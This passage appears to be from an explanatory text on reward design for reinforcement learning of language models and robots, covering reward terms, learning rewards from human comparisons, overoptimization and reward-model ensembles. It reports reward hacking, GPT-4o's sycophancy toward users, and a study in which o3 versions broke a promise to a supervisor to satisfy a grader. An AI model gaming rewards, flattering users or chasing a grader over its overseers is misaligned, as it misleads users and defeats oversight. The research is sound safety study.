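These results may have the same cause. If all the answers in a group are equally correct, only their format differs, and the division enlarges that small difference to full size. This helps if the small reward is for something the designer wants, but does harm if the model can earn it without doing the task. GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so a weight of 0.1 keeps a reward small as long as some groups in the batch contain successes. If every attempt in the batch fails, the final normalisation enlarges the small reward again.

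### Fifty extra rewards for school arithmetic

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether adding reward terms improves a model. They used GRPO to train Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Three base rewards were always present. Two checked the format, and the third ranged from 3 points for the right number to −2.5 for a missing one.

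Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote 50 candidate rewards in five rounds of ten. Ahmadi and colleagues trained the small model for 500 steps on the base rewards plus each candidate in turn, and gave Kimi K2 the ranking before the next round. After this search, which took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card, they added three to ten of the best candidates to the base rewards with equal weights.

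They ranked the rewards by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Each answer here counts as right, wrong or unreadable, so F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy. F1 and accuracy therefore always give the same ranking, and accuracy is easier to interpret. In the last column, a correct number outside the required tags also counts as right.

| Added to the three base rewards | Accuracy | Accuracy, any format |
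|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.8% | Not given |
| Best single reward | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Top three | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Top five | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Five, one from each round | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Top ten | 64.8% | Not given |
| Five at random | 2.4% | Not given |

One well-chosen extra reward raised accuracy by 21 points, but adding more had no clear benefit. The best sum of rewards scored only 1.1 points higher than the best single reward, and when averaged over three training runs it scored slightly lower, at 64.6 per cent. The model trained on the top three rewards together scored worse, mainly because it often put its answer in the wrong place. When answers in any format were accepted, all the combinations scored about the same.

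Formatting could also explain part of the 21-point gain, because the study does not report an any-format score for the base rewards alone. It also does not report the untrained model's score, so the gain is only over GRPO with the base rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the rewards using the same 1,319 test questions they used for the final results, which favours candidates that happened to suit those questions.

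Most of the 50 candidates had little effect, with F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.65, compared with 0.609 for the base rewards alone. The best one gave 3 points for a reasoning section of at least three lines, whatever the lines contained. The model wrote about six lines on average, with more lines and more arithmetic in correct answers than in wrong ones. It did not simply pad its answers to three lines, even though the reward looks easy to exploit.

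Three candidate rewards failed badly. One penalised the model if the right answer appeared in its reasoning, to discourage copying, and the model learned to avoid writing the right number. Another gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, which cut short the reasoning on harder problems. The worst gave 5 points for a correct answer with no more than 30 words of reasoning, and smaller bonuses for correct answers with longer reasoning. The model stopped reasoning and guessed, and its accuracy fell to 3.0 per cent.

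Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. That explanation fits the first two rewards, but the worst one applied only when the answer was correct, so this condition doesn't make every bonus safe. The five random rewards happened to include the worst one, which explains most of their collapse. The comparison shows that one bad term can overwhelm seven others, but it is little evidence of how five ordinary terms would do.

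### Two checkable rewards in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case for a reward with few terms comes from a much larger project. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems using two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward came from fixed rules. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran code on a set of tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags, but neither reward specified how the model should reason.

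Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

The starting accuracy helps explain why such a sparse reward was enough. The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each question. If each answer had a 15.6 per cent chance of being right, 93 per cent of groups would contain at least one correct answer (1 − 0.844¹⁶). Real problems vary in difficulty, so some groups would still contain no correct answer, but the model had plenty of successes to learn from, unlike a robot arm that has never opened a drawer.

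DeepSeek avoided neural reward models, which are trained networks that score answers, for this reasoning work. It says that in large-scale training the language model tends to find answers that such a network scores too highly, and that retraining the network to correct this takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

The two rewards did not measure readability, and R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

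DeepSeek tested the effect of this term on a 7B model. The term kept the language consistent throughout training, whereas the model mixed languages more and more without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the term. DeepSeek kept it despite the lower coding scores because people prefer readable answers.

R1's final training stage used reward models as well as rules. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each general request came from either the helpfulness or the safety data and received only the corresponding score, so the two scores could not conflict on the same answer. In one experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the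 last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

Some tasks need several rewards because no single score covers them. Ye and colleagues tested CapRL, an earlier captioning model whose training rewarded captions that help answer questions about an image. Compared with the model it started from, CapRL gained 12.6 points on a test of usefulness but lost 16.6 on a test of judges' preferences, and its captions were about three times as long. When Ye and colleagues trained with rewards for correctness, coverage and good writing together, the gains on the same two tests were 5.0 and 30.2 points. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn recorded notes into editable music programs. They included a readability reward because a program that lists every note can reproduce the music perfectly and still be useless to edit.

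### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning with many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

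The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a risk to mental health. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The new signal, based on user ratings, probably encouraged sycophancy too, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

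Adding a reward term can change which answer scores highest, even if the existing terms stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user rating gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the designer adds the rating with a weight of 1, the totals are 1.3 for the frank answer and 1.4 for the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the rating's weight exceeds 0.75.

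OpenAI published neither the reward weights nor an experiment that removed the new signal, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI describes its view of their combined effect as an early assessment.

The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, as expected if it had learned to please users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model.

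The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

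In the same account, OpenAI maintains that more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, and it did not conclude that it should use fewer of them. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

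## Learning the reward from human comparisons

OpenAI added its users' ratings to many other reward signals. Another proposal replaces hand-written terms entirely. People compare examples of behaviour and choose the ones they prefer, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains with the network's output as its reward. For a self-driving car, nobody has to decide how many points a smooth ride is worth, as long as people can recognise good driving.

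### From choices to rewards

A reward model outputs a number for each step, as a written reward function does. To compare two short clips, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each, which gives the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The Bradley–Terry model treats the probability that a person prefers one behaviour to another as a logistic function of the difference between the two behaviours' total rewards. Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent. Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

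Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

where y is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1, so that P = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to R₁ − R₂ is P − y, which is −0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising answer moves the totals almost three times as strongly as an expected one.

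The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Adding 5 to the reward for every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy, for example by removing a robot's incentive to end the episode early by falling. The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so the designer has to set it some other way.

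### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences, but on much simpler tasks.

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard algorithm trains it on the predicted rewards. The program selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the policy continues training on the updated rewards. The program also shifts the rewards so that they average zero, because the comparisons don't determine their absolute level.

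Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues made themselves in less than an hour. They considered it unclear how anyone would write a reward for this behaviour, so there is no hand-written reward for comparison.

They made that comparison on eight standard robot tasks, hiding each task's reward from the policy and using it only to score the results. With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched those trained directly on the written rewards. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the written rewards. Christiano and colleagues suggest the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. But training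 on the learned reward was less stable, and its results varied more.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals. People favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

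### Ratings, demonstrations and descriptions

A comparison carries little information. If both clips are terrible, the person can only call them equal. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrected versions of a clip, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They simulated all the feedback using the true reward or policies already trained on it, with 10,000 clips or groups for each kind.

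In three environments, some of the learned rewards produced policies as good as those trained on the true reward. In others, such as the four-legged Ant and a swimming robot, the results were much worse. Scores for groups of situations generally worked best, but each simulated score was the average true reward for the group, which comes close to revealing the reward the method is supposed to learn. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such scores would be hard to collect from people.

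*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method for learning a reward function from ratings. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return and uses the mean squared difference between rank and rating as the loss. If clips rated 1, 2 and 0 get the ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. R4 smooths the ranking slightly so that the network can learn from it.

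They compared R4 with an older rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons, giving each the same number of labels. The table shows the true return at the end of training, averaged over five runs, out of a possible 1,000.

| Task | R4 (ratings) | Best of three comparison methods | Older rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 627 | 77 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 293 | 239 |
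| Cheetah, running | 748 | 502 | 111 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 142 | 438 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 215 | 467 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 30 | 5 |

R4 had the highest score on five of the six tasks, but the labels came from the true reward, and R4 received unusually fine-grained ones. For the walking task, it started with 16 rating classes, eight of them for returns below 100. A person could hardly grade bad walking so precisely. A choice among 16 classes can also carry four times as much information as a choice between two clips.

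Eight people also gave ratings, and training used 100 from each person for each task. They chose their own scales, which had 4 to 12 classes. On Hopper, R4 reached an average return of 1,410 with their ratings, compared with 724 for the older method. Policies that Metz and colleagues trained on Hopper's own reward averaged about 3,300. The training settings differed, but 100 ratings were probably a poor substitute for that reward.

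Both studies also found that a learned reward can resemble the true one without training a good policy. On the cheetah task, the rewards from PEBBLE, one of the comparison methods, had a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.88 with the true reward, compared with 0.60 for R4's. Yet PEBBLE's policies scored 464 and R4's scored 748. Metz and colleagues found high agreement but poor policies for Ant, and the reverse for a humanoid. The coefficient can help people choose between written rewards, but agreement on recorded behaviour does not show how well a policy will learn.

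### The hints move into the instructions

Raters still have to be told what counts as good. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which Ant was "standing upright", and this made human feedback much more useful than the simulated judge's on that task. The written reward included a similar bonus, but the bonus helped less. Kharyal and colleagues told raters of a robot arm that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and ranked typical behaviours for them. By the standard of the driving audit, these instructions are hints. Raters can use judgement when applying them, unlike a fixed formula, but a bad hint will still mislead them.

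People comparing video clips also can't judge anything the clips don't show. The standard robot tasks penalise large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because torque is invisible in a video. A reward model trained on such clips would have no direct way to learn to protect a real robot's motors.

The cost of feedback depends mainly on how long each judgement takes. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computer time for an Atari run cost about $25. At the same speed, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. This may still be cheaper than weeks of tuning weights, but answers from a language model take longer to judge than two-second clips. The main experiments on how reward models fail therefore use another model instead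 of people to make the judgements.

### When the reward model changes

Unlike a written reward, which stays the same during training unless the designer changes it, a reward model changes whenever it is trained on new comparisons. An action that earned a high reward earlier in training may therefore earn less later, even though the task is the same.

An off-policy algorithm also keeps old rewards in its replay buffer. Suppose the program stored a step with a predicted reward of 0.4, and the updated reward model now gives it −0.1. If the buffer keeps the old number, the critic learns from two contradictory reward functions at once. R4, like several earlier methods, recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update. The two-stage curriculum for robots similarly recombined its stored rewards using the current weight.

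Relabelling corrects the data, but the critic and the policy still need time to adjust, as they do in the curriculum. Kharyal and colleagues therefore ask for feedback often at first and less often later, which gives the policy more time to adapt between updates. Their tests don't isolate the effect of relabelling, so they don't show how much instability it prevents.

Christiano and colleagues limited the problem by using policy-gradient methods, which discard old data, and by keeping the spread of the rewards constant. They also adjusted one algorithm to explore more, because a policy that has stopped exploring can't respond to a new reward.

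Freezing the reward model would avoid these shifts, but it causes a worse problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy soon reached situations that the comparisons had not covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. Metz and colleagues froze their reward models and did not expect policies to get much better than the ones that had supplied the clips, because better behaviour would lie outside the reward models' training data.

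### Too much optimisation

DeepSeek avoided reward models for its reasoning work because policies tend to find answers that such models score too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this harms language models. Because human labels are expensive, they treated the scores of a large reward model as the true scores. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then train a policy on a small model's score and check the true score at any point.

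They used PPO and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as its square root, the true reward followed

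best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. As an invented example, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers it to 1.16, even though the predicted reward of the chosen answer is higher.

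Random errors explain only part of this. If the true quality of answers and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Selecting high-scoring answers then raises true quality, though by less than it raises the score. True quality falls only if the reward model is especially wrong about the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

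More data and larger reward models delayed the fall in true reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the best true reward. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues had found that larger policies sometimes exploited a flawed reward more.

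Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but this does not remove the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the PPO curve also fitted these methods.

A newer study gives a more precise account of how much extra feedback helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, their theory says that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

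√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is much smaller than log M, the policy could still improve, and if K is much larger, the policy starts to exploit errors. The measured peaks followed √log M closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

This curve flattens quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by about 1.02, from 2.53 to 3.55. An equal further gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the formula holds that far. The trend also held when about a third of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so it is still unclear how well the formula describes full reinforcement learning.

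### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can also learn to predict what the grader rewards and aim for that. Its behaviour will then look right whenever the grader and the developer agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this by making the two disagree.

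Researchers took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task.

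| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with users, the leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

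The grader in these documents was an automatic scorer of code, so the study does not directly test reward models trained on human choices. But it points to a fault that better labels may not correct. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy that accurately predicts the grader's preferences gets high rewards. Training then does not push the policy to change. The same applies to a written reward if the policy can work out what that reward measures.

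### A written reward as evidence

Comparisons are not the only source from which a program can infer what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward as a clue to the designer's goal. The program starts with a set of possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this function if each were correct:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

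The main assumption, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The written reward therefore provides strong evidence about situations in that environment and little about anything else.

Suppose a designer tunes a delivery robot's reward in a yard with paving and grass. The robot later works in a yard with a pond, where a route through the water would gain 5 points by shortening the trip. The written reward has no term for water, so a robot that maximises it drives in. Inverse reward design instead treats the value of crossing water as unknown, because the designer tuned the reward where there was none. Crossing might be worth 20, 0 or −20 points. If these are equally likely, their average is 0, and the shortcut still has an expected gain of 5 points. The method therefore adds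 risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one version, which maximises the worst-case reward. In the worst case the shortcut loses a net 15 points, so the robot goes round the pond.

It would also go around a harmless puddle, and a robot that treats everything new as dangerous may get little done. The assumption about designers is only roughly true, since many of the Hungry Thirsty experts discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. But the method suits cases like that of participant P23, whose reward worked only when the food was near the water. Inverse reward design would treat that reward as evidence about the near layout and leave the right reward for the far layout uncertain.

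### Choosing between a learned and a written reward

A learned reward is the better choice when people can recognise good behaviour in a short clip but can't describe it in a formula, and when they can keep giving feedback as the policy improves. The backflip meets both conditions, as do many stylistic qualities, such as a natural walk or a clear explanation. Designers otherwise approximate these qualities with a dozen reward terms.

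A written reward is preferable when a program can check the result, as with DeepSeek's mathematics problems, or when raters cannot see the quantity that matters, such as motor torque. It is also better suited to rare events such as crashes. Clips of a second or two seldom contain a crash, and choices between them reveal little about how much risk a passenger would accept over 2,000 km. With a written reward, the designer can at least set a crash penalty deliberately and work out how much risk it allows.

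Many real tasks have both kinds of requirement. A walking robot might need a learned reward for its gait and a hand-written penalty for torque, and the designer would again have to choose their relative weights.

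## Averaging several reward models

A policy exploits a reward model by finding behaviour that the model scores too highly. If a second model, trained separately, gives that behaviour a realistic score, the average of the two is less wrong than the first score alone. In a reward ensemble, several reward models, called members, estimate the same quantity, and a rule combines their outputs into one reward.

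Researchers also use "ensemble" for a combination of different metrics or rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists ensembles among the ways to make reward models more robust, but it also refers to an ensemble of different metrics. Ahmadi and colleagues call their sums of reasoning rewards ensembles.

From here on, an ensemble means several estimates of one quantity, such as how smooth a ride is. Perfect estimates of smoothness would agree, so any difference between real ones is error, which averaging can reduce. Measures of smoothness and speed would differ even if both were perfect, so averaging them sets how much speed counts relative to smoothness but removes no error.

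### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores that k members give to an answer:

mean: (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

minimum: the lowest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ

penalised mean: mean − λ × variance

The variance measures how much the members disagree, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some researchers instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or use the median. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from four members, with λ = 0.5.

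| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.1 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choice | | A | C | B |

The mean still selects answer A, which the first member badly overrates. The minimum rejects A, but it also rejects B because of a single low score. The penalised mean selects B when λ is between about 0.04 and about 0.67, A when λ is lower, and C when it is higher.

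Taking the minimum works only if the members share a zero point. Comparisons don't determine a reward's overall level, so one member might score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do. Its scores would then never be the lowest and would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because a constant offset raises the mean score of every answer to a prompt equally.

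### How much error averaging removes

Suppose each member's score is the true value plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the mean is the sum of the k errors divided by k. Its variance therefore contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by k²:

Var(mean error) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

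The second part shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first part, ρσ², stays the same.

| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 4 members | With 10 members | With any number, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 82% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.5, four members remove 37.5 per cent of the variance and no number of members removes more than half.

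Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same result as an effective number of members, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Four members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. They measured the errors of four real reward models and found an effective number of only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The true number may be higher, because they measured the errors against another model's scores, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four members share.

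### Early tests on language models

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model in place of human judges. The large model had 7 billion parameters, and the ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they reversed 25 per cent of the large model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They trained five ensemble members on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data.

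In the first experiment, the ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. With clean labels, all three rules raised the final true score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain reached about 75 per cent, but the mean still led to overoptimisation, and the true score eventually fell. It did not fall with the minimum or the penalised mean.

With PPO, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which lowered performance. Ensembles of four or five members did about equally well, and clearly better than ensembles of three.

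Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO with noisy labels. The variance between members rose by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, and by about 20 per cent when it trained with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers like A, which some members score too highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less favourable conclusion. Two of their three tasks used real human preferences, and they varied the ensemble members more. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on general text. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that did not.

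On ordinary test comparisons, all 25 models were about equally accurate. But given the same 16 answers, two models with different pretraining ranked different ones first more than half the time. The preference data therefore does little to determine how a reward model scores new answers.

When the task was summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90 per cent. The three combination rules gave similar results, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble members' errors. Evaluation with a second judge, which was not trained on those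 data, also showed an advantage for ensembles but revealed more reward hacking.

Some errors appeared in every reward model in the ensemble, even when the models had different pretraining. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean reward, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

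In the table of invented scores, such an answer would be a fourth row with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 8. All three rules would choose it, and the disagreement penalty would be zero. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree mainly about borderline answers similar to those in the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers very unlike the training data, where all the members can make the same mistake.

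### When more members converge on the wrong reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved what happens as an ensemble grows. They assume that each member comes from an independent run of the same training procedure, that all rewards are bounded, and that the policy exactly maximizes the ensemble's mean reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

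Under these assumptions, as n grows, the true reward of a policy trained on the average of n reward models approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's expected reward model. The expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models. The limit is the policy that training on the true reward would produce if the procedure is right on average, but the best policy for the biased reward if all the runs share a bias.

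A shared error can have a large effect because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. If every reward model overrates long answers by 1 point, the average does too, however many models it includes. This error multiplies the odds of a long answer by 2.7 at τ = 1 and by about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

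The 1/√n rate is also little help in choosing the number of ensemble members, because the bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/τ)/τ, where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1, that is 7.4 at τ = 1 but nearly 5 billion at τ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles. In their other experiments, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the theoretical optimum, so real training may exploit a shared error less thoroughly than the theorem assumes.

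### Shared errors and a limited search

Afrin and Shihab studied a search through a fixed number of answers instead of an ideal policy. They split each member's error into a part c that all members share and an individual part u, independent of c and of the other members' parts. For k members,

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

The shared part doesn't appear in the second line, so a penalty for disagreement can't reduce it. Afrin and Shihab also prove that it can't be determined from the members' scores alone. If long answers were really 3 points worse and every member overrated them by 3 points more, the scores would be the same.

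Finding a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality. A program can check a sum, but other measures are less dependable. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models that might serve as such a measure. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Their main theorem limits how far the ensemble overrates the answer it selects from K candidates. Apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt, the expected overstatement is at most

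√(2v ln K)

This assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors are normal, v is the variance of the mean error.

Selecting from more answers can cancel the benefit of an ensemble. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between errors is 0.5, a single reward model that selects from 32 answers has a limit of 2.63. Four members reduce the limit to 2.08, but it returns to 2.63 if they select from 256 answers. With an unlimited number of members, it reaches 2.63 at 1,024 answers.

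Afrin and Shihab tested the combination rules on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A small language model generated 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. The table shows how often each rule selected a correct answer on 120 test problems.

| Rule | Correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
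| Penalised mean of five | 10.8% |
| Perfect selection | 36.7% |

The minimum and the penalised mean each got one more problem right than the mean, so the test can't show which rule is better. The mean of the five models was 2.8 percentage points better than the single models were on average, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. The test is narrow because only about 3 per cent of the candidate answers were correct.

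Another approach is to be cautious about unfamiliar behaviour even when the reward models agree. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a new policy to do well under the worst case among all reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy on a reference policy's behaviour. That worst case can become more severe as the new policy moves farther from the reference policy's behaviour.

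In their language-model test, an ensemble of small reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. Its worst-case reward was also lower than their method's, as expected, since their method optimises the worst case directly. They see the two approaches as compatible because an ensemble could supply the proxy.

### The cost of extra members

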